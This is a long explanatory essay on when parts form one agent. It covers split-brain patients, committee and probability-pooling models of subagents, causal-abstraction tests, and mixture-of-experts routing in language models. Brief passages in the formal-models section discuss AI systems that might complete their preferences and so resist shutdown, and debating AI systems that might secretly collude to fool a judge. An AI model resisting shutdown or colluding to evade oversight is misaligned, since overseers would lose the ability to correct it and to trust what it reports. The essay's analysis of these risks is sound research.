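In another experiment, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left. He guessed aloud what it was while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number should be higher or lower, and he eventually got it right. This looks like two agents playing a game, but de Haan and colleagues point out that one agent who knew the digit but couldn't find the word for it might behave the same way.

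### How many minds?

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered the possible answers. The patient might have one mind, in the left hemisphere, while the right hemisphere works without one. Nagel thought the left hand's actions were too intelligent for that. She might have two minds, one of which can't speak, but then it is strange that she behaves like one person outside the experiment. Or she might have one mind that takes in everything. She would then have been aware of both "hot" and "dog" without being able to put them together, and Nagel couldn't conceive what that would be like. Finally, she might have one mind in ordinary life and two during the experiment, but Nagel objected that nothing in the experiment seems capable of producing so large a change.

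Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients. According to *Split Brains*, Parfit also held that there is no answer to how many minds they have. This is less mysterious than it sounds if a mind is a kind of collective. In a civil war, we may know which towns each side held and who obeyed whom, and still find no right answer to how many countries there were.

*Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes another view, defended by Tim Bayne and others, that the patient has one unified experience although parts of it are available only for some purposes. On this view, she experiences both words together, but her voice can report only one and her left hand can draw only the other. The view is consistent with the experiments but hard to test, because the patient would say and do the same things if she had two separate experiences.

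Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, two subjects of experience and two agents, but is only one person. She calls the two thinkers L and R, after their hemispheres. In her online summary of the same title, she points out that L, who does the talking, says "I" about whatever either of them has done. L may say "Why did I do that?" about something the left hand did, but never "She did it". On Schechter's account, being a person like us depends on this kind of self-consciousness, so two thinkers who don't tell themselves apart can make up one person.

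Even if there are two minds after the operation, there need not have been two before it, just as a dam can turn one lake into two. De Haan and colleagues report the argument that the two-mind view does imply two minds before surgery, and that this is a reason to doubt the view. If the implication held, everyone with an intact brain would already be a pair of conscious agents, which is a much stronger claim than Minsky made.

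### Reports from the whole visual field

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose complete cuts they had confirmed with scans. As expected, the patients couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could report the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, and recognise it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. This was also true of the answers they felt confident about, which makes it less likely that they were guessing without awareness. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) defends the same view and adds that the processes that split are automatic.

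Pinto's results may mean that one agent controls the whole body and receives two streams of information that don't fit together. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. But their review also describes several ways two agents could produce the same answers. Signals may cross between the hemispheres through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the upper part of both arms, but not over the fingers of both hands, so one hemisphere may be able to point with the hand that the other normally controls.

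Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz prefer a third explanation, cross-cueing, in which the signal travels through the body. Suppose a dot appears at the upper left and the patient's eyes twitch towards it. Her left hemisphere can detect the twitch, so she can say "upper left" although it never received the picture. Identifying one of four positions takes only 2 bits, and identifying one of 32 familiar objects takes 5. Comparing two unfamiliar shapes would require far more, which may be why patients can say where something was but fail at such comparisons.

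A careful repeat of the experiment would have to watch the patient's eyes. In a conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reports that his group did this with some German patients and found no sign of unified control. The report is short and doesn't show that Pinto was wrong about his own patients. The German patients had their operations within the last few years, whereas earlier patients had lived with a divided brain for much longer and so had more time to develop ways around it.

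### One centimetre of fibres

The German group includes a patient, BT, whose surgeon had intended to cut the whole corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon stopped with about a centimetre left because a nearby artery was becoming congested. The remaining centimetre is part of the splenium, the section at the back, which anatomists associate mainly with vision. If the standard map of the corpus callosum is right, BT should be able to combine what he sees on the two sides and very little else.

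Bekir and colleagues compared him with three patients whose surgeons had made a complete cut. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the corresponding place on either the same hand or the other hand. The disconnection score is the share of correct answers on the same hand minus the share on the other hand. It is 0 for an undivided person and close to 1 for a complete split.

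| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0.87 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |

BT passed all the other tests too. In 9 out of 10 trials, he correctly said whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on both sides. NR was right in 4 out of 10, about what guessing would give. TJ, by contrast, said she felt nothing when she had an object in her left hand, though she had correctly located every touch on that hand. She also couldn't arrange four cubes into a square with her right hand and blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then completed most of the patterns without trouble.

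A companion study by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned patients at rest to see whether activity in regions on opposite sides of the brain rose and fell together. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the study compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. Four patients had complete cuts, one still had about 62 percent of the corpus callosum, and BT had about 10 percent. The four with complete cuts had lost most of the coordination between the hemispheres. In the other two, coordination looked nearly the same as in healthy people, including in networks that have little to do with vision.

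### A threshold?

BT is not most of the way to TJ's condition, as he would be if unity declined in proportion to the number of fibres. The results fit a threshold somewhere between no fibres and a tenth of them intact. Tononi's integrated information theory predicts a sharp threshold. In the 2026 abstracts, Christof Koch explains that as a surgeon cuts the fibres, there must be a point at which each hemisphere alone has more integrated information than the two together. Losing a few more fibres would then turn one mind into two. Koch takes the German patients as support.

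The support is weak, since nobody has measured integrated information in these brains. The group also has no patient between 0 and 10 percent, the range where data would be needed to tell a sudden change from a quick but gradual one. Bekir and colleagues mention earlier patients with only the splenium left who had lost some abilities and kept others, which looks like partial unity. However, doctors tested some of them within six months of surgery, and one may have had a smaller remnant than BT's, so their losses might have been temporary or the remnant too small.

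Time probably matters, because BT's tests took place about six years after his operation. Miller suspects that the brain reroutes signals through the remaining fibres, mostly within the first year. Nobody tested BT soon after surgery, so we don't know whether he was ever divided. People born without a corpus callosum show even more clearly how a brain can adapt. They often have none of the problems that follow a complete cut, and *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* reports normal coordination between the hemispheres in eight such adults, who, like TJ, have no callosal fibres.

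This is a problem for anyone who infers the number of minds from the size of the channel between them. Unity seems to depend on how well each side can use what the other has, and a brain that has had years to reorganise may do this through a narrow or unusual link. A looser bandwidth criterion is still possible, on which unity needs enough exchange by any route. "Narrow" is also relative. If the fibres are spread evenly, BT has about 20 million left. At one bit per second each, they would carry half a million times as much as speech, which linguists put at roughly 40 bits per second. Many of the fibres no doubt carry much the same signal, but together they still carry far more than two people exchange in conversation.

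There are too few patients and trials to support finer conclusions. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues class as chance because someone guessing would do at least as well about 6 times in 100. The result could just as easily mean that some information was crossing between the hemispheres. BT is a single case, and all these patients had severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains were organised before surgery.

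### One body, two bodies

Some of the unity that patients show in daily life may come from outside the brain. Both hemispheres are always in the same place, hear the same conversations and depend on the same bloodstream. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, while they watched 15 minutes of film. Activity in the two hemispheres was more coordinated during the film than at rest, including in areas beyond those for sensation and movement. Two strangers in a cinema also show similar brain activity when they watch the same scene, so this kind of coordination is not evidence of a single mind. It may still help a patient's hemispheres act as one, since they are reacting to the same events at the same time.

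This helps to explain why experimenters have to work so hard to make the division visible. They flash an image to one side of a dot that the patient is looking at, so that only one hemisphere receives it. Outside the laboratory, she would turn her head and both hemispheres would receive it. Korsgaard argues that having a single body forces a person to act as one agent. Her argument fits these patients well, whatever we say about their experiences, because their two hemispheres can't, for example, take separate jobs.

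Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are nearly the reverse of split-brain patients. They are joined at the head, and their doctors have reported a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the deep structures that relay signals from the senses. Most of what the public knows about its effects comes from journalists and a television documentary. Susan Dominus wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. She also wrote that each girl said "I" and that she never heard either say "we". Philosophers have discussed the twins in journals, but they rely largely on such reports. There seems to be no published experiment on what passes between the twins that compares with the tests on split-brain patients.

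If the reports are accurate, a link inside the head can carry a taste from one person to another without making them one person. The bridge may be too narrow to unite them. But the twins also grew up with two faces, two voices and two sets of preferences, and their family has always treated them as two girls, whereas everyone around BT has treated him as one man. We could not learn from fibre counts alone which of these differences keeps the twins two people.

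## Formal tests for when parts make up one agent

Some researchers start with what the parts want, or how the parts respond when something changes, and work out mathematically what follows for the whole. This is more abstract than counting the connections between two brains, which doesn't tell us whether they act as one. The researchers' definitions are exact enough to test on small examples.

### A committee with vetoes

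Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a holiday together and can trade one booking for another. Booking A is a week in Rome with breakfast, A⁻ is the same week without breakfast, and B is a week in the Alps. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, A⁻, B, and Ben ranks them B, A, A⁻. They accept a trade only if it leaves neither of them worse off.

As a couple, they prefer A to A⁻, because both of them like breakfast. They have no preference between A and B. If they hold A, Ann refuses to swap it for B, and if they hold B, Ben refuses to swap it for A. The same is true of A⁻ and B. Economists call such preferences incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If the couple were indifferent between B and both A and A⁻, they would also have to be indifferent between A and A⁻, but they prefer A. So no utility function, which gives preferred options higher numbers, can describe their choices.

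Economists and AI researchers often argue that a sensible agent must have a utility function, because otherwise someone could drain it of money through a series of trades. This can happen to agents with circular preferences. The three directors who choose factory sites by majority vote, for example, would pay a little each time to swap the second site for the first, the first for the third, and the third for the second, which they started with. Ann and Ben can't be exploited this way. A travel agent would have to move them from A to B, then from B to A⁻, and then charge them for the return to A, but Ann would block the first swap and Ben the second. Since they accept only trades that leave neither of them worse off, no series of trades can make either of them worse off.

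Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that a committee of this kind is a better general model of an agent than a single utility function. He showed that if the number of options is finite and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes has exactly those preferences. Each member scores every option, and the committee will trade one option for another only if no member's score goes down. In the example, A scores (2, 1), A⁻ scores (1, 0) and B scores (0, 2), with Ann's score first. The smallest number of members that works is the order dimension of the preferences, which here is two.

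Committees are especially useful for describing systems whose preferences depend on their history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, but the reverse if he has come from Philadelphia. His choices look inconsistent until we treat reaching New York from Washington and reaching it from Philadelphia as different outcomes. He can never swap one for the other, so he can't have a preference between them. Financial markets are a more important case. What a market will buy at given prices depends on which traders have become rich, and traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth. A market can therefore be very hard to exploit and still have no utility function.

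Human choices also seem to depend on history. Evolution presumably favoured animals that didn't waste resources, but Wentworth saw no reason why it should have favoured animals whose preferences ignore the past. He guessed that a person behaves roughly like a committee of utility maximisers. If an AI could one day read someone's values from a scan of all the connections in their brain, he would bet that it would find several such maximisers negotiating with one another.

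The mathematics doesn't support this guess about brains because it concerns only choices. Two systems that make the same choices are represented by the same committee, even if they work differently inside. Someone who likes breakfast and always keeps the holiday she has already booked will choose as Ann and Ben do, but we can't conclude that she has two sets of wishes inside her. The proof also covers only choices between outcomes that are certain. Wentworth described the version with uncertainty as "a wide-open problem".

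### What vetoes cost

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members would welcome, and that the members can obtain those gains by signing a contract.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally likely to start with booking A⁻ or B, and don't yet know which. Someone will then offer them B if they hold A⁻, or A if they hold B. If they use their vetoes, they will refuse either offer, so they will go to Rome without breakfast half the time and to the Alps half the time. But suppose they agree beforehand that Ann won't veto a swap from A⁻ to B and Ben won't veto a swap from B to A. They will then go to the Alps half the time and to Rome with breakfast half the time. Their chance of going to the Alps is the same, but Rome now comes with breakfast, so both expect to gain.

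The deal would be less fair if they were going to start with B, the Alps, three times out of four. Keeping both promises would cut the chance of the Alps from 3/4 to 1/4, and Ben might well refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When the couple sign, Ann gives up her veto for certain, and Ben gives up his with probability 1/3. Ann's concession gives a 1/4 chance of the Alps, and the cases where Ben keeps his veto add 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The total is still 3/4, but the remaining 1/4 chance is now of A instead of A⁻.

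Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers one option to another but doesn't rank a third against either, as with B in this example. They argue that a contract can always improve on such preferences. Without strong incompleteness, we can sort the options into groups and rank the groups from best to worst, which gives a utility function. Subagents therefore have a reason to keep making contracts until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version.

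Wentworth and Lorell also list some difficulties. If Ann and Ben disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, and any negotiation can break down. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but judge every later trade only by its immediate result. They answer that this is realistic for systems whose preferences a designer or evolution settles in advance.

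The argument has a further weakness, because the loss comes from the veto rule, which incomplete preferences don't require. Ann and Ben could instead accept any swap between bookings they don't rank, provided they never take one that both of them like less than a booking they have already given up. They could then go from A⁻ to B to A if the offers came in that order, but never from A to B to A⁻. They would have to remember which bookings they had given up, but they wouldn't have to agree about Rome and the Alps. It is therefore doubtful that every sensible committee must become a single maximiser.

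The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such a system would have an incentive to complete its preferences, which might remove the safeguard.

Both versions of the theory allow agency at more than one level. Ann and Ben remain two agents after they sign, but the couple also behaves like one. If both give up their vetoes, an outsider who knew only which trades they made would take them for a single person who likes A best, then B, then A⁻. A test based on choices therefore can't detect the separate members of a committee once they have resolved their disagreements.

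### Pooling probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) allow for uncertainty by representing an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They assume that an agent favours whatever it makes likely. The idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that animals act to bring about what they predict. A hungry animal, for example, predicts that it will eat and acts to make that happen.

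Lee and colleagues then ask how several agents could combine into one. Let *P*ᵢ(*o*) be the probability that member *i* gives to outcome *o*, and let βᵢ be the member's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A linear pool takes the weighted average:

*P*(*o*) = β₁*P*₁(*o*) + β₂*P*₂(*o*) + …

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, with the weights as powers, and divides by whatever number *Z* makes the results add up to 1:

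*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … ÷ *Z*

Linear pooling amounts to picking one member at random and letting that member decide. Logarithmic pooling lets any member veto an outcome, because it multiplies the members' probabilities and a single zero makes the product zero. Logarithmic pooling also fits language models well, because a model's last step converts token scores into probabilities in a way that makes adding scores from several components the same as multiplying their probabilities.

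Lee and colleagues measure a member's welfare as the logarithm of the probability that the member gave to the outcome that occurs, because developers train language models to maximize this quantity on real text. A member gains by joining a pool if its expected welfare is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when the member does so alone.

Suppose two members of a mind, with equal weights, choose its dinner. One chooses fish with probability 0.299, meat with probability 0.001 and pasta with probability 0.700. The other chooses fish with probability 0.001, meat with probability 0.299 and pasta with probability 0.700.

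| | Fish | Meat | Pasta | Each member's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.700 | −0.618 |
| Second member alone | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.700 | −0.618 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 | −0.531 |
| Linear pool | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.700 | −1.467 |

For the logarithmic pool, fish and meat each get √(0.299 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0173 and pasta gets 0.700. Dividing these by their sum, about 0.735, gives the probabilities in the table. Using natural logarithms, the first member's welfare alone is 0.299 log 0.299 + 0.001 log 0.001 + 0.700 log 0.700, or about −0.618. Weighting the same logarithms by the pool's probabilities gives about −0.531. Both members gain because each has nearly eliminated the dish that only the other likes, so they almost always have pasta. With a linear pool, each would get a dish it strongly dislikes 15 percent of the time, and both would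 be much worse off than alone.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never leave some members better off and none worse off. Their formula for member *i*'s gain is

Δᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

where H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pool is from the member's own distribution and is never negative. A linear pool is always at least as spread out as its members are on average. The weighted average of the gains therefore can't be above zero, so if one member gains, another must lose.

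Logarithmic pooling fails in the same way when there are only two outcomes. If member *i* gives the first outcome a probability *x*ᵢ and the pool gives it *x*, the member's gain is (*x* − *x*ᵢ) log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)). Suppose two members choose fish over meat with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. Their pool chooses fish with probability about 0.786. The moderate member gains about 0.075, but the other loses about 0.250, because the pool's probability always lies between those of its members. If one member had leaned towards meat, both would have lost. With a third outcome, members can give up what only one of them wants and get more of what they both want.

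With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain, but this isn't guaranteed. Some agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights would leave them all better off. An agent also can't split into near-copies of itself and have every copy gain.

### Are probabilities preferences?

The theory depends on reading probabilities as preferences, which is often wrong. A forecaster who thinks there is a 90 percent chance of a storm may not want one. The reading is more plausible for a language model, whose probabilities determine what it writes next. But a model continuing a badly spelled letter will give further misspellings a high probability, and it would be odd to call misspelling its goal.

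Even if we accept the reading, it is unclear what the members gain. The first member's welfare would be highest if dinner were always pasta, at log 0.700, or about −0.357, compared with −0.531 in the pool. The member could get this result by itself by never choosing fish, but in the theory it chooses fish about 30 percent of the time. Since it isn't acting to maximise its own welfare, it is hard to see its joining the pool as a bargain.

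If the member also likes variety, we could add the entropy of its dinners to its welfare, which would explain why it sometimes chooses fish. The total would then equal −KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ), which is zero if the pool is identical to the member and negative otherwise, so no pool could make any member better off than it would be alone. The theorems about mutual gain therefore seem to need a kind of welfare that the agents themselves don't pursue.

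The theory also does little to identify an agent's parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some chance can be the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. Suppose a mind chooses fish, meat and pasta equally often. Those choices could come from an equally weighted pool of subagents with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), who disagree mildly about fish. They could also come from an equally weighted pool of subagents with probabilities (10/12, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/21, 10/21, 10/21), who disagree strongly about it.

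Requiring every member to gain rules out some of these divisions, including both pairs in the example, since nobody gains by joining a pool that gives every outcome the same probability. But it never leaves exactly one division. A member's gain changes smoothly as we adjust its probabilities, so if one set of subagents all gain, slightly different sets will too. Lee and colleagues accept that their subagents need not match any circuit or persona that researchers could find in a trained model.

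This approach allows agents at any number of levels, since replacing a member with subagents that pool to it doesn't change the whole. But Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a pool while one of its subagents loses. They give the example of someone whose goals fit those of a productive group but whose desire for sleep conflicts with them.

### Predicting what happens after a change

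Choices and probabilities describe how a system behaves in its current circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider how it would behave if someone changed those circumstances, because a system that pursues a goal should adapt. They start with a detailed causal model that specifies what affects what and how each agent would revise its strategy if something else changed. They then ask whether a simpler model with fewer agents would give the same predictions.

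We can predict the effect of a change, such as a new tax, in two ways. We can put the tax into the detailed model, let every agent adjust and then summarise the result. Or we can translate the tax into the terms of the simpler model and let its single agent adjust. If the two methods agree for every change that the translation covers, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one, and the group counts as a collective agent.

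The actor-critic program, in which the actor follows the critic's predictions, passes this test. Suppose it chooses between two headlines for a web page and receives a reward of 1 whenever a reader clicks. If 20 percent of readers click on the first headline and 70 percent on the second, the critic will learn to predict 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor will pick the second. A single agent trying to maximize its reward would do the same. If the owner then changes the program to reward it only when readers don't click, the predictions will change to 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor will switch to the first headline, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair and the single agent match in this way for any rewards and any reader behavior.

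Together, the actor and critic have a reason to influence what readers do, because readers' clicks determine the reward. Examining them separately would miss this, because neither appears to have such a reason on its own.

The result doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the simpler model leaves the critic out. Suppose an engineer freezes the critic's predictions before the owner reverses the payments. The actor will keep choosing the second headline, although the first now earns more. The pair behaves like one agent only while the critic can learn.

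Having the same goal isn't enough to make two agents one. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café. Meeting at the new café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the old one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If each chooses the best response to what the other is doing, they may keep meeting at the old café, because neither would gain by going to the new one alone. A single agent that controlled both of them would send them to the new café, so they fail the test. But if each considered how the other would respond to a change, they would both go to the new café and pass. Whether the friends are one agent therefore depends on how we suppose they reason.

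Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member's strategy ever changes in response to changes elsewhere, as with traffic lights on fixed timers. This holds as long as the simpler model doesn't treat different causes of the group's behaviour as the same. They hope that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters were secretly acting as one agent. The proof doesn't apply to debaters that learn from each other, which are the ones most likely to collude.

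### Five countries

To try the idea on a larger group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from her own country's pollution *q* up to a point, and suffers from the world's total pollution *Q*. Her utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. They then reduced citizens' values of *a* by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute.

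The simpler model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the form *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². A country does best when *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*, so it pollutes less when the world pollutes more. To estimate *D*/*B* for a country, the researchers changed the preferences of people elsewhere and measured how the country responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to estimate *A*/*B*, and tested the model's predictions on 500 new sets. They compared these with a baseline that always predicts the pollution there would be if nobody's preferences had changed.

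| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline's error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them an incentive to be honest. The country then chooses the level of pollution that gives its citizens the highest total utility. The sum of formulas of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² has the same form, so each country was certain to behave exactly like one agent, and the remaining error comes from estimating that agent's formula. The 95.0 percent improvement therefore mainly confirms that the method works.

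The median vote is a better test because a country that follows its middle voter was not guaranteed to behave like an agent with that utility. The model still predicted pollution well, but the baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the changes entirely. A neural network might have predicted pollution equally well directly from the changes, without treating countries as agents. Pollution is also a single number, so these votes can't produce the kind of contradiction that arises when judges vote on connected questions.

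In the third version, each country draws a citizen by lot and that citizen's preferences decide. The model did worse than the baseline, although the researchers had given it an estimate of *D*/*B* based on the citizens' real preferences to improve its chances. Some of the error may reflect chance, because a model that predicts a single number will do badly whenever the outcome depends on a lottery. The result therefore doesn't show by itself that a country with a random dictator has no goals of its own. Lee and colleagues have a different reason to distrust random dictators, which is that their linear pool also works by lottery and can't benefit every member.

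With median voting, the citizens are agents in the detailed model and the countries are agents in the simpler one, and both models predict the countries' pollution. The test doesn't single out either level as the real one. A government that wants to know how its neighbours will respond to a treaty can save a lot of calculation by treating them as five agents, but it needs a model of the citizens to find out who will vote against the treaty.

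Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the same test to groups of language-model agents, but leave that to future research. The household assistant and its seventeen copies would pass if they always reorganised their work the way a single agent with one goal would, for instance when the owner changed her instructions or the router blocked one of them.

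## Mixture-of-experts models and ensembles

Two of the four ways to build the phone assistant, a mixture-of-experts model and an ensemble, have names that suggest a group of people. Engineers chose these names, so they are weak evidence about the parts. To find out whether either system is a collective, we have to look at what each part does, what it gets from the others, and whether it could work without them.

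### One token, eight experts

OLMoE is a small mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer. It has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. When it processes "plays" in "Michael Jordan plays", attention brings information about Jordan into the hidden state of "plays", a list of 2,048 numbers. In a dense model, one feed-forward network would then process that list. In OLMoE, a router picks 8 of the 64 experts to process it.

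The router is a table of weights with one row for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each number in the hidden state *x* by the corresponding weight in that expert's row and adds up the products. It then turns the 64 scores *s* into positive shares that add up to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₆₄))

The eight experts with the largest shares all receive the same *x*. Each produces its own list of 2,048 numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*). The layer's output, in the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, is

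*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *g*ᵢ counts as zero for the 56 experts that the router passed over. The model adds *y* to the hidden state and moves on to the next layer.

In a smaller example, there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the router picks two, and the hidden state is (5, 2). The shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the first two experts run. If the first produces (3, −1) and the second (1, 4), then *y* is 0.64 × (3, −1) + 0.24 × (1, 4), or about (2.17, 0.30), and the new hidden state is (7.17, 2.30). Nobody could tell from those two numbers that two experts contributed, or which two.

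The router selects 8 of 64 experts afresh in every layer for every token, from 4,426,165,368 possible combinations. With 16 layers, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 16,000 selections. The experts chosen in a layer can't exchange information, since they all receive the same input *x* and only later layers receive the sum of their outputs. They are therefore unlike a typical committee, whose members talk to one another and work together for longer than a single token.

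No single expert produces an answer, either. Each expert's output is a small adjustment to a token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The model produces "basketball" only after the last layer, when 128 expert outputs and 16 rounds of attention have gone into that token's hidden state.

### Experts that did divide a task

The name "mixture of experts" fitted better in 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They trained several small networks to tell four vowels apart, using measurements of many people's speech. The vowels formed two pairs of similar sounds, and different networks came to specialize in different pairs. Another network, the precursor of today's router, learned which expert to use for each sound.

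The experts divided the task because of how the researchers measured error. Suppose the right output is 10, two experts produce 6 and 14, and each has a share of one half. If we blend the outputs and compare the result with the target, the blend is 10 and the error is zero, so training changes neither expert. If we instead compare each expert with the target and average the squared errors, we get ½ × 4² + ½ × 4² = 16. Training then pushes each expert to produce the whole answer itself. Whichever does slightly better on a certain kind of case gets more of those cases, and so becomes better at them. Jacobs and his colleagues used a refinement of this second measure.

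Modern mixture-of-experts language models blend the experts' outputs and pass the result through the remaining layers, and training measures the error only in the final prediction. An expert that would predict badly alone can therefore still improve the combined output. Experts can still specialise, but training does not push each one to predict well by itself.

### The same few experts everywhere?

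In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts in OLMoE and two other models divide questions by subject, with chemistry going to some experts and law to others. They took exam questions from 57 subjects, grouped them into nine fields, and recorded the share that the router gave each expert. For each field, they listed the experts with the highest average shares, as many as the model uses at a time.

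They compared these lists by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, which is roughly what we would get if half of the pairs of fields shared all eight of their top experts and the rest shared seven.

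In each layer, between one and five experts ranked high for nearly every field, and together they received up to 70 percent of the total share. Wang and colleagues call these experts a standing committee. Common words such as "the" and "in", and words that set up a question, such as "which" and "suppose", tended to go to the committee, while technical terms went to many different experts. When the researchers disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model's accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the layer. It also stopped answering more than a third of the questions.

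Two limits of the study call for caution about what looks like strong evidence for a core of generalists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't disable other experts for comparison, so we don't know how much damage losing any few busy experts would do. They also recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question. Exam questions in chemistry and law probably end in much the same way, so those choices may reflect the format more than the subject.

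In a further test on web pages in ten languages, Wang and colleagues again found small committees with large shares. But in 6 of the 14 layers for which they report both tests, the committee for web pages shared no members with the committee for exam questions. The committees seem to be stable across subjects within one kind of text, but much less stable across kinds of text.

### Closing brackets

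To find where each expert matters most, Herbst and colleagues measured the size of its contribution to the hidden state, *g*ᵢ times the length of *E*ᵢ(*x*), and collected the 20 passages in which this was largest. They didn't use the share *g*ᵢ alone because an expert can receive a large share and still produce numbers close to zero. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's job. Another model tested the description by trying to pick out, from 20 new passages, the 10 in which that expert was active. Most descriptions did well on this test.

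The experts turned out to have narrow functions. One in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Another, in the first layers, helps complete chemical names that the model receives in fragments. A few specialize in something like a subject, such as patent law, the administrative geography of Iran, or abbreviations in Dungeons & Dragons.

The researchers also tested whether the experts' descriptions were accurate. They gave a model only the descriptions and had it write sentences in which a trigger word should activate the expert and the expert should help predict the next word, the target. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 experts in OLMoE this way, and in most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. In 80 percent of cases where the sentences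 were written for a different expert, the router didn't pick the tested expert.

The 20 inputs that activate an expert most strongly may not be typical of the inputs it handles, however. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what predicts the router's choice of expert. They broke the model's hidden state into thousands of fine-grained features, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, and found the 20 that best predicted each expert's selection. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The average was 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI.

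An expert in these models has many specialities that are only slightly more related than chance would produce. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, engineers often add a penalty in training to keep the router from sending everything to a few experts. When a small batch of training text is mostly about one or two subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread those subjects over all the experts instead of giving each subject its own.

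### Looking inside the experts

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why some researchers find experts that specialize in subjects and others don't. They examined neurons, the small units inside each expert. One layer of Qwen3 has 98,304 of them. A neuron's importance for a subject depends on how strongly it responds to texts on that subject, how large a share the router gives its expert, and how far its output moves the hidden state.

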